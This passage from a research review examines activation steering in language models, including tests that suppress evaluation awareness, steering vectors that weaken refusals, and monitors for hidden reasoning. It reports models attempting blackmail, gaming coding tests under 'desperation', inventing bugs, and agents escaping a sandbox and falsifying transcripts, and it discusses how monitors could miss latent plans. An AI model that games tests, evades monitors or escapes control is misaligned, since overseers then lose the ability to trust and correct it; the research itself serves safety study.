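Three checks support the measure. Responses to evaluations generally scored higher than responses in ordinary use. Steering towards or away from test awareness moved the score in the expected direction on all six evaluations tried. Rewriting prompts to sound more natural lowered the score or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations tried. But a score of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. Measuring fifty tokens can easily miss a brief suspicion in a long response, and on the blackmail test the method found less awareness than the model expressed in writing.

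The Jacobian lens gives a partly independent comparison. Gurnee and colleagues scored activations by how strongly the lens promoted "fictional" and "simulation" compared with 100 unrelated words. This score separated points that the descriptions had marked as aware from other points with an AUC of 0.853. It was less good at separating evaluations from real use, as only 10 of the 16 evaluations scored higher than ordinary Claude conversations.

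Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions make false claims about the input text "at a substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat as training continued. Most of the false claims were related to the text. Deleting a true claim usually worsened the reconstructed activation more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. The researchers therefore used the descriptions to generate hypotheses and tested those by other means.

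One such test changed Opus 4.6's apparent motive. The system prompt promised a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. The model usually gave an even one, such as 42, without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the description at one token of the system prompt, changing the reward for even numbers to a penalty, and steered the model with the difference. This increased the share of odd answers more than steering with a random vector did.

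The edit did not name any odd number, so it cannot have worked merely by making the model more likely to say a word in it, as the "mouse" edit might have. However, the behaviour was fragile and did not seem to recur when the researchers used the public version of the model.

### Steering with desperation

Concepts unrelated to evaluation can also change strategic behaviour. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used them to steer the model. In one set of programming tasks, the model sometimes failed repeatedly and then wrote code that passed the tests without solving the problem. A representation associated with desperation grew stronger in the model's reasoning just before it took this shortcut. Steering with that representation moved the rate of shortcuts from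 about 5% to about 70%.

The "panic" that the lens showed when Opus 4.6 invented a bug fits the same pattern, but nobody tested whether removing it would have made the model more honest. The steering result doesn't show that Claude feels desperate, because the same directions represent an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or the assistant. Strengthening the direction for desperation may make the whole situation resemble a scene about a desperate person, and the model may simply continue that scene.

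Showing that added desperation can cause cheating is easier than showing that desperation normally causes it. The desperation representation rises before the model takes shortcuts without steering, which makes a normal role more plausible. A more direct test is to remove the representation in runs where the model would otherwise have cheated, and suppressing it brought the rate of shortcuts close to zero.

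### Did the edit reveal the blackmail or cause it?

If the edit removed only Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested, the 7% rate in the blackmail test estimates how often the model would attempt blackmail in a similar situation that it believed was real. If the edit also impaired the model's judgement, that damage may have caused some of the blackmail.

Removing these directions may have damaged abilities other than recognising tests. Opus 4.5 seems to have used the concept "fake" to recognise fabricated search results, and any careful assistant needs it to detect fraud. The removed directions also included "scenario", "experiment" and the word fragment "hypoth", which could help a model think through what might happen if it acted. In ordinary use, a model would keep all of these concepts even when it did not suspect it was being tested.

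The obvious control is to remove 28 unrelated directions and check that the model still never attempts blackmail. Gurnee and colleagues describe no such control for this test, although they used comparable ones in other experiments. In one, they hinted at a country and asked the model to name a different one. Removing the hinted country's direction in early J-space layers made the model fail about five times as often, while an equally large edit to another country's direction had a much smaller effect. The blackmail result may also depend on which concepts they removed, but nobody has shown that it does.

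They ran a different kind of control on Haiku 4.5, after training it to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. The tests never asked for a reflection, yet the model became more honest. The researchers then removed directions for words about ethics and reflection from both the trained and the original model. Higher scores mean more dishonesty or deception:

| Test | Original model | Original, words removed | Trained model | Trained, words removed |
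|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a bug that an agent had invented | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Role-play with hidden instructions to deceive | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the first test, removing the concepts undid most of the training's effect and did not affect the original model, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. On the second test, the removal also made the original model worse. That result is ambiguous because the original model may already have relied on those concepts to some extent, or the removal may have harmed its judgement in other ways.

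In the blackmail test, the model's reasoning supports the first reading. Under the edit, it treated the shutdown as real but still refused on ethical grounds in most runs, so the edit did not destroy its ability to reason about right and wrong. Recognising a test quite likely helps to restrain Sonnet 4.5 in this scenario. The 7% figure is less useful as a forecast, because it comes from six versions of one story and from a model that could no longer use the concept of fakeness normally.

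Researchers could avoid the side effects of editing the model by rewriting the blackmail scenario until the lens and the descriptions no longer showed any sign of a test. They could then count blackmail attempts in the unedited model. A rate near 7% would support the first reading, though rewriting the scenario might also change how tempting blackmail is. The rewriting experiments in both studies measured the model's awareness but not its behavior.

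Another approach is to steer models whose behaviour outside tests is already known. Hua describes training models to act differently when they are being evaluated. An experimenter can then suppress such a model's evaluation awareness and check whether it behaves as it does when nothing suggests a test.

Evaluation awareness does not necessarily change a model's behaviour much. Anthropic found that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5, a later model, could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, and that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than its predecessors. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

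## How reliably concepts can be steered and what a result proves

Most experiments so far steered only a few concepts, so they reveal little about how often steering works. Few compared steering with prompting. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 500 concepts in *AXBENCH* and found that prompting worked better.

### Prompting against steering on 500 concepts

A concept in this benchmark is anything that a short phrase can describe, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers took the concepts from the labels of sparse autoencoder features for Google's Gemma 2 models. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary responses. The researchers used these examples to make steering vectors and probes at two layers each of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models.

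The steered models then answered everyday instructions. Another language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), how well it fitted the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), or 0 if any rating is 0

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a response that is full of the concept and ignores the instruction scores 0. The researchers tried each vector at 14 strengths, chose the best strength using half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. For comparison, they had a language model write a prompt for each concept.

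| Method | Detecting the concept (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, which trains an edit to the activations | not tested | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting beat every steering vector at all four layers. In the smaller model, the best vector came close, scoring 0.633 to prompting's 0.698. In the larger model, prompting scored above 1.07 and no vector scored above 0.630. LoReFT, which also changes activations but which Wu, Arora and colleagues count as fine-tuning, roughly matched prompting in the smaller model. The result is therefore mainly evidence against steering by adding a single direction.

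Methods that detected a concept well did not necessarily steer towards it well. Probes were among the best detectors but almost the worst at steering. Choosing the autoencoder feature that best detected a concept, instead of the one with the matching label, made steering slightly worse.

The feature labels mostly describe particular words rather than more abstract ideas, so the benchmark is a better guide to steering towards topics than towards a disposition such as autonomy.

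### The same concepts, extracted differently

Some of these failures may come from how researchers make the vector. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) studied 512 concepts of five kinds: fears, love of a particular place, personas, academic expertise and moods. For the fear of marriage, they asked a model for its thoughts on 400 statements such as "Life is what you make of it". Half of the prompts began with an instruction to play someone who is afraid of marriage.

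All the prompts end in the same few tokens, which mark the start of the model's turn. Earlier work took activations from the same one of these tokens at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate for fears ranged from 9.3% to 74.5%, depending only on which token was used. The best token for fears was the worst for moods, though it still steered 72.5% of them. With the token from earlier work, steering succeeded for 49.3% of all the concepts.

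The attention-guided method chooses a token separately at each layer, taking the one that attends most to the added instruction. This raised the success rate to 78.2%. The researchers then stopped labelling each prompt simply as having the concept or not. They trained the vector to predict how strongly the chosen token attends to the instruction:

y = sum of the attention from the chosen token to the instruction's tokens (0 if there is no instruction)

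Graded labels take into account that an instruction matters more in some prompts than in others. For example, someone playing a person afraid of snakes will answer a question about their greatest fear differently, but probably not a question about the colour of the sky. With these labels, the method steered more than 90% of the concepts, and the best version steered about 95%.

Hundreds of concepts that had seemed impossible to steer were therefore steerable. This does not overturn the AxBench result, because the concepts and the scoring were different. Davarmanesh and colleagues also made each vector from prompts that ask for the concept outright, so prompting would presumably have produced most of these concepts too. Jailbreaking is an exception, because the researchers used steering to stop models refusing requests, which is hard to do with a prompt.

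### What predicts whether a vector will work

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs that steering would be unreliable in the activations used to make steering vectors. Braun steered Llama 2-7B-Chat towards 36 behaviours, using questions with two possible answers. Braun made each vector from 250 pairs of prompts and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions, with a range of 3% to 50% across behaviours.

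One predictor was whether the training pairs agree with each other. Each pair k gives a difference Δₖ between two activations, and the steering vector v is the average of these differences:

agreement = average of cos(Δₖ, v)

Suppose two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If the differences are instead (3, 1) and (−1, 3), which are just as long, the average is (1, 2) and the similarity falls to 0.71. The average is also shorter, because the differences partly cancel. For Braun's most steerable behaviours, the individual differences were about twice as long as their average, compared with more than four times as long for the least steerable.

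The other predictor was how well the vector separates the two kinds of activation. Braun projected every activation onto the vector and calculated

d′ = |mean with behaviour − mean without| / √(average of the two variances)

The toy prompts in the introduction had scores of 10, 16 and 16 with the concept and 4, 2 and 6 without it, which gives a d′ of about 4.3. Behaviours with higher agreement or higher d′ showed larger steering effects and fewer shifts in the wrong direction. These correlations come from one model, but both measures can be calculated with little compute before any steering.

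Braun also wrote the training prompts in seven different ways. The resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but behaviours that were hard to steer with one type of prompt were usually hard to steer with the others. Braun concludes that the problem lies in how the model represents the behaviour, not in the prompts. The attention-guided results are a reason for caution about this conclusion, since Braun extracted every vector using plain averages.

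A feature's connections to later layers also give a clue to what steering it will do. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, preliminary notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, compare two features that both seem to mean "green". Both are active when a model reads "What is the color of grass?", and both promote the word "green". Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feeds into later features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

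They then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar features and asked it to guess which one in each group would steer the model. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activate each feature most, and 0.381 when also given the downstream connections. The connections seem to help, but the test was small and the guesses were still poor.

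Their most relevant example concerns features for desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one of the candidate features made the model attempt blackmail when amplified. It was also the only one connected to features about acting on desperation, whereas the others led to features about discussing it. Tracing connections this way might help show whether a "planning" feature leads only to talk about plans.

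### Why the same vector affects prompts differently

Steering effects vary between prompts partly because of the S-shaped response that Bigelow and colleagues describe. In their account, steering shifts the log odds of a behaviour by the same amount for every prompt. A shift of 2 raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but raises 1% only to 7% and 95% only to 99%. The same vector can therefore seem powerful when the starting probability is near 50% and useless when it is close to 0% or 100%.

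A fixed shift would move every prompt in the same direction, so it cannot explain why a third of Braun's questions moved the wrong way. It may have fitted Bigelow and colleagues' data so closely because they chose behaviours on which they expected steering to work well. When the training pairs give conflicting directions, their average can point the wrong way for some prompts. Another reason, suggested by the green features, is that a direction matters only if the prompt engages the computation that uses it.

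### Rotation, curved paths and vector length

Adding a vector changes both the direction of an activation and its length. The toy activation (1, 2, 2) has length 3 and a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the vector (3, 1, 0). Adding the vector gives (4, 3, 2), which raises the similarity to 0.88 but also stretches the activation to a length of 5.4. Rotation, also called spherical steering, makes the same turn and keeps the original length:

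h′ = ‖h‖ · (h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖

Here the result is roughly (2.2, 1.7, 1.1). *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* separates the two effects in seven language models. It finds that the models represent concepts mainly in the angle, which favours rotation, but that length still affects later layers and how stable steering is. The strength α therefore doesn't fully describe an edit. The same vector turns a short activation further than a long one, and two methods that turn an activation equally far can still differ in side effects.

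Some concepts may not lie along a straight line. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* studies how Llama-3.1 8B answers questions such as "What day comes five days after Sunday?" The activations for the seven days form a rough circle. A straight line from Monday to Friday passes inside the circle, where the model's activations do not normally lie, and steering along it produced words that are not days of the week. Steering along the circle moved the answer through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn.

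Goodfire also searched, without using the circle, for edits that would produce this natural sequence of answers. Those edits traced nearly the same curve, which is good evidence that the model uses this shape. A curve is easy to fit for days because they have a known order, but it is much less clear what the successive points on a curve for "planning" or "autonomy" would be.

### Does the model use the direction?

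Researchers often take a steering result to support three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. Adding the vector changes the model's behaviour.
2. The model itself uses that direction to produce the behaviour.
3. The model represents the concept at the place of the edit.

The experimenter observes only the change in behaviour, and the edit might have worked because it was unnaturally large. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found two such cases in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They showed a model ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then tried to restore the right answer by editing the last token's activation at one layer. In the table, a value of 1 means the edit had the same effect as copying in the activations from an unshuffled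 prompt at that layer and all later ones.

| Edit at one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Activation copied from the unshuffled prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Other directions, as long as the full vector | 0.175 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |

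The effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' activations. When scaled down to that typical length, they had almost no effect, so they were not simply restoring what the model would normally compute at that point.

This doesn't discredit steering in general. Shih and colleagues tested one layer and one task per model, which they had chosen because steering worked well there. In other work, such as the tool-call patches by Gong and colleagues, natural activations have been enough to change behaviour. Researchers can answer the objection by reporting a vector's effect when it is scaled to the size of the natural change.

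An edit of ordinary size can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how patching one direction can work through a normally dormant pathway. Suppose a network copies its input into h₁ and h₃, keeps h₂ at zero and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, so h₁ doesn't affect the output. An input of 1 gives the activation (1, 0, 1) and the output 1, and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and the output 5. The difference between the activations is (4, 0, 4), and its component along the direction (1, 1, 0) is (2, 2, 0). Patching the first run with the second along only that direction adds this component, which gives the activation (3, 2, 1) and the output 5.

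The patch reproduces the second run's output perfectly, although the network normally relies on h₃ alone. One check is to drop the part of the direction that no later computation uses, here h₁, and patch again. Only h₂ remains, and because it is zero in both runs, the effect disappears.

Copying h₁ and h₂ in full is another check. It gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. The direction (1, 1, 0) has an effect of +4 only because the perpendicular direction, (1, −1, 0), has an effect of −4. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that such effects add up in general, at least approximately:

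effect of the whole activation ≈ effect of one part + effect of the rest

A single direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the rest of the activation pushes the output the opposite way. This was common in experiments that trained a direction to have as large an effect as possible. The trained direction had a larger effect than the whole activation at most of the places tested inside the models, including some where copying the whole activation had no significant effect. Most of the excess disappeared when the direction was instead trained to match the network's natural effect. So a very strong effect is not, by itself, better evidence that a direction carries the concept.

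Another objection is that many vectors may work equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) note in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that adding a small edit αv to an activation changes the output scores by roughly αJv, where J is the matrix of the scores' sensitivities to the activation. If a vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then v + v₀ works exactly as well as v. In their experiments, adding a random vector perpendicular to v hardly changed a classifier's scores for how formal, polite or truthful the steered text was.

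The paper's evidence for interchangeable vectors is weaker than it looks. When the perpendicular vector was as long as v, adding it changed the next-token scores 54% to 105% as much as the steering itself had. In one case, two vectors pointing in partly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54) led to similar sentiment scores, possibly only because neither changed the sentiment much.

Besides, if v₀ does nothing, then v and v + v₀ work through the same component, which the model may well use. The objection is stronger when the rival is a vector for something else. In the Qwen model that Shih and colleagues tested, an equally long vector from another task restored the past tense at least as well as the intended one, but in Llama no rival vector worked nearly as well. Researchers therefore need to test each vector against others of the same length to measure whether it is specific to its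 concept.

The vector may also just favour certain output words. Shih and colleagues changed which label stood for which answer without changing the underlying task. Without steering, the models followed the new labels, but the vector's effect did not reverse to match, and part of it stayed tied to the original word. Researchers can test for this problem by removing the part of the vector that directly promotes the words. Wu, Wang and colleagues did this for tool names, and steering in the middle layers still worked almost every time.

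The most convincing evidence that a model uses an edited value comes from what it does with that value next. Shih and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. Part of the state is a bit, 0 or 1, that depends on the order of the moves. They edited the activation at this bit's token to represent the opposite value, but left the written token unchanged. The model then applied the next move to the edited value in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for edits along random directions. When they changed the next move, the result changed with it, which could not happen if the edit only pushed the model towards one output.

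An ordinary steering vector also produced the target state on this task, in 64% of cases, but at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the directions that held the bit. Similar behaviour can therefore come from quite different edits. The model had learned to store the state, so the experiment doesn't show that models without this training store it as cleanly. It does suggest a test for planned rhymes, in which one could replace "rabbit" with "green" at the line break of a poem whose second line has to be in French. If the model uses the edited activation as its plan, the second line should lead up to "vert".

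### Is the concept located there?

Even if a model uses a direction, it may hold the same information in other places. Wang and Veitch give the clearest warning. With ordinary steering vectors, steering the 16 attention heads picked out by probing made their model far more truthful than steering random heads. That gap, which looked like strong evidence that truthfulness was located in the chosen heads, largely disappeared once they optimised the edits. They then chose 24 heads at random from 1,024 and edited them one at a time. For five of these heads, the edit worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, and none of the five had stood out in the probing results.

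These heads may not all store truthfulness. Every head adds its output to the same residual stream, so an optimised edit to almost any of them can add a signal that later layers can use. The same pattern would also appear if the heads stored redundant copies of truthfulness.

Researchers can test where a concept is located by making the same edit in many places. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "green" edit changed the rhyme only when made at the line break. This contrast is much better evidence of location than a single successful edit, although an optimised edit might still work elsewhere. Researchers can also damage the proposed location, but a backup can hide its importance, as happened when Maar and colleagues blocked access to the line break in Gemma 3 27B.

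*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examined causal tracing, a form of activation patching that researchers used to find where models store facts. The paper found that the layers identified by causal tracing were not a reliable guide to the best layers to edit.

### When steering fails

A failed steering attempt does not show that the model lacks the concept. The experimenter may have taken activations from the wrong token, as with the fears that went from 9.3% to 74.5%, chosen too low a strength, or moved along a straight line when the concept's representation is curved. A direction may also detect a concept well but steer it poorly. In AxBench, the difference between average activations steered more than twice as well as a probe trained on the same examples. This may be why Yap's risk probe steered much less effectively than the tool-use probe, even though it predicted its label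 just as well.

Copying whole activations gives stronger negative evidence, because it doesn't depend on finding the right vector. For example, Ma and Rui's all-layer patches are good evidence that most of their large models do not use the rhyme information that probes could read at the line break. Copying at only one layer is less conclusive. In Shih and colleagues' experiments, copying at one layer did almost nothing, but copying at that layer and all later ones restored the right answer on every prompt.

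A planning vector that has no effect would therefore mean little on its own. It would mean more if the researchers had tried several tokens, layers and strengths, and shown that the same procedure could steer the same model towards another concept of similar complexity.

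## Side effects of steering on safety and oversight

A vector that reliably steers a model towards its intended concept can also have side effects. The best-measured one is fewer refusals. Safety training teaches chat models to decline harmful requests, but several studies in 2026 found that steering with vectors that have no obvious connection to harm makes models decline these requests less often.

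### How a harmless vector weakens refusals

Subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones gives a refusal direction r, and adding r makes a model refuse more. Suppose that r has length 1 and that refusal becomes more likely as the score r · h rises. Steering with any other vector v changes that score:

r · (h + αv) = r · h + α(r · v)

As an invented example, let r = (0, 1, 0) and v = (3, −1, 0). The vector v lies mostly along the first coordinate, and its cosine similarity with r is only −0.32. But steering with v at α = 1.5 still lowers the refusal score of a harmful request from 2 to 0.5.

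Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, looked for this effect in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They made vectors for traits such as openness, self-awareness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and measured how often the steered models gave harmful answers to harmful requests. With plain requests, steering typically changed this rate by less than 15 percentage points. With simple, well-known attack prompts, the change often exceeded 30 points, and the largest rise was 57 points and the largest fall 50.

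A trait's name was a poor guide to its effect. Sycophancy and openness generally raised the rate, as one might expect, but vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and for opposing LGBTQ rights lowered it. The latter also made models refuse many harmless requests. Cosine similarity with the refusal direction was a much better predictor, with correlations of −0.92 to −0.95 in five of the six models, though the smallest model showed no such relationship. The published statistics imply only about nine vectors per model, so the exact correlations are uncertain.

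However, removing the refusal component from each vector reduced its average effect by only about 15% to 25% in those five models. Overlap with the refusal direction therefore helps identify risky vectors but does not account for most of the damage. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers restore the removed component.

Even a vector for output format can weaken refusals. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) used only harmless examples to make one vector for complying with requests and another for writing JSON, a structured data format. The JSON vector raised the share of valid output from 61% to 74% in Llama-2-7B-Chat. But both vectors made the three models they tested more vulnerable to attack, and some automated attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time, even though the attackers could neither see nor change the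 vectors.

The compliance result is unsurprising, since that vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed. Xiong and colleagues attribute the JSON result to the first few tokens of the reply. Refusals tend to open with a few stock phrases. Steering towards a different opening makes those phrases less likely, and once a model has started to answer, it tends to continue.

### Removing the damage

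Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, show that this side effect can mostly be avoided. They search for a direction to ablate from the steering vector instead of assuming that the standard refusal direction is responsible. The search tries to make the steered model refuse harmful requests at least as often as the unsteered one, under the constraints that the vector keeps its intended effect and does not cause extra refusals of harmless requests. Whenever the vector violates either constraint, the search gives that constraint more weight.

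They tested vectors for power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction from people). The table shows the rate of harmful answers, averaged over plain requests and six kinds of attack, three of which the search did not use.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vectors | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
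| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The repaired vectors kept 88% of the intended effect in the larger Qwen model and slightly strengthened it in the other two models. They did not noticeably increase refusals of ordinary harmless requests. In Llama, however, they caused up to about four percentage points more refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous than the original vectors did.

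The Llama results also show that overlap with a single direction is too simple an explanation. Reversing v reverses the sign of α(r · v), so if adding a vector weakens refusals, subtracting it should strengthen them. This roughly held in the Qwen models, but in Llama both adding and subtracting the vectors weakened refusals under several attacks.

The harmful part of a steering vector can be hard to isolate even when it is separable. For the corrigibility vector in Llama, dropping both constraints produced a vector that raised false refusals by 50 points and reversed the intended effect. The method works because it measures all three outcomes together. But it judges the intended effect from written answers, so it is unclear whether a repaired vector would still change what an agent does.

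### Can a model tell that it is being steered?

Researchers who steer a model in a safety test usually assume that it cannot detect the edit. The evidence from models without special training is mixed. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that open-weight models reported injected vectors at moderate rates and never reported one that was not there. Base models lacked this ability, which appeared after post-training. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the models wrote nothing while the steering was active, so they could not detect it by noticing strange output of their own.

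Steering can make a model appear to detect an injected thought simply by making it more likely to answer "yes". In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), steering Llama-3.1-8B had this effect both when the model was asked whether it had detected an injected thought and when it was asked unrelated questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" This may not apply to larger models, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives evidence against a simple bias of this kind in the models it studied. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B distinguished steered from unsteered runs better than chance but could not reliably distinguish steering from a change to the input text, so they may have detected only that something was unusual.

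Models detect steering far more reliably after being trained to do so. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report whether a vector had been injected and to name its concept. On concepts absent from training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3% of injections.

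They expected detection to depend on how far an edit stands out from normal variation:

detectability = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Here Σ describes how activations ordinarily vary between prompts. If activations typically vary by 1 unit along a direction, an edit of 2 units scores 2. If they vary by 4 units, the same edit scores 0.5 and is much harder to notice. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate was close to zero at strengths below 1 and above 90% at a strength of 2.

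The trained models did not detect every kind of edit. Gemma detected 91% of the vectors taken from one type of probe, all of them close in direction to the training vectors, but only 1% of those extracted by another method, which pointed in quite different directions. It correctly ignored random vectors 94% of the time.

Detecting a vector did not help the models resist it. When researchers steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, the trained version of each gave the intended wrong answer more often than the original. In Gemma, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This is partly because strong steering made the original models write nonsense, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

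The training also made Qwen 2.5 32B more likely to comply with harmful requests. Without any steering, the trained model complied with 23% of them, compared with 1% before training. Fonseca Rivera and Africa attribute this to fine-tuning itself, which can weaken refusals even when its purpose is harmless. If so, a different training method might avoid the problem. Gemma's score on grade-school mathematics also fell from 82.8% to 13.0%.

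### What detection would do to a steering test

Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to remove the model's cues that it was in a test. If a model can detect the suppression, the suppression itself becomes a cue. The model might then behave well because it suspects a test, and the experimenter would underestimate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use.

Steering with random vectors, a common control, does not rule this out. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that random directions changed neither Sonnet 4.5's stated suspicion nor its behaviour, which shows that the direction mattered. But the detectors that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained also missed most random vectors, while they detected vectors for real concepts. Steering with vectors for unrelated concepts at the same strength would be a better control.

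An experimenter could also ask the steered model whether it notices the steering, but a "no" would be weak evidence that it doesn't, because Fonseca Rivera and Africa cite work in which open-weight models showed internal signs of detection that their final layers suppressed. Smaller edits should be harder to detect, which is another reason to keep them close to the size of natural changes.

So far, this is more a reason to improve controls than to discard steering tests. Fonseca Rivera and Africa asked their models directly about injections. They did not test whether a model would detect one unprompted during a safety test and behave differently as a result. They also added vectors, whereas the blackmail experiment on Sonnet 4.5 removed directions, and removal may be harder or easier to detect than addition.

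### Steering towards agentic concepts

An agent that asks fewer questions gives people fewer chances to stop it. Yap measured a large drop in questions with the autonomy vector, and Chen and colleagues showed that asking less can leave an agent with a poorer idea of what the user wants. One reply is that many questions are unnecessary, and that people who must approve everything may stop reading what they approve. Developers can also put checks outside the model, where steering can't switch them off, for example by having the program hold every payment until someone confirms it. Such checks are better suited to actions that a developer can list in advance than to unexpected ones. Neither study measured whether steered agents did more harm or whether outside checks could replace the lost questions.

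Another concern is that a vector for reducing a tendency can also increase it if the sign of α is changed. Chen and colleagues used the same vector to stop tool calls and to trigger them. The usual reply is that anyone who can edit activations already controls the model or the software running it, and could retrain the model or change its instructions instead. Hoscilowicz's results support this, since short prompts alone greatly changed instrumental behaviour. A published vector may therefore add little to what a malicious user could already do.

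That reply does not cover honest mistakes. Some extraction methods produce a direction whose sign is arbitrary, so a developer who doesn't check the sign could strengthen the tendency they meant to reduce. The Llama results also show that reversing a vector does not necessarily reverse its side effects.

The best-measured concern is that a vector may change behaviours not covered by its label. In Llama-3.1-8B, the original corrigibility vector, which someone might add to make a model safer, raised the rate of harmful answers by 18 points. Yap's deference vector likewise made an agent ask the user fewer questions. Developers can test a vector broadly before using it and remove any damage they find, as Li and Kasneci did for refusals. But this protects only the behaviours they test, so a repaired vector could still, for example, make an agent less likely to ask before deleting files.

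### Plans that a text monitor cannot read

Much oversight of reasoning models relies on a person or another model reading their chains of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes this approach as promising but imperfect and possibly fragile. Hanna and Ameisen point to latent planning as one reason to worry about relying on it.

Recent models seem to do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

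The latent plans that researchers have demonstrated extend only a few words ahead, or at most to the end of a line of verse. Secretly sabotaging a software project would probably require many coordinated actions over thousands of tokens, and a monitor could see those actions even if it could not see the plan. Solving a mathematics problem without writing out the steps is also quite different from pursuing a hidden goal throughout a long task.

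This is evidence against the strongest version of the worry, but it doesn't set an upper limit on latent planning. Most of the experiments used short texts and fairly small open models, and the tools they used can miss plans. Also, a model may not need a long plan to mislead a monitor. Claude Opus 4.6 didn't mention that a tool's result conflicted with its own answer, apparently without planning to deceive anyone. A model could leave out similar information at each step of a task because of a stable disposition, with no plan connecting the steps.

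Oversight can also fail for more ordinary reasons, such as when no monitor is running or when agents can alter the record. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its chain-of-thought monitor, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have caught the early activity more than a day before the breach, but the monitor was not running. METR, an evaluation group that investigated, found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale.

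### Monitors that read activations

Activation-based monitors could help with both unwritten reasoning and altered transcripts, because they do not depend on what the model writes. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey describes Anthropic's shift from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

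These tools have done well in audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents given the team's natural language autoencoders outperformed agents without them, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. However, the autoencoders' descriptions of activations can be false. An auditor can check a doubtful description with another experiment, but doing so for every response in daily use is hardly practical.

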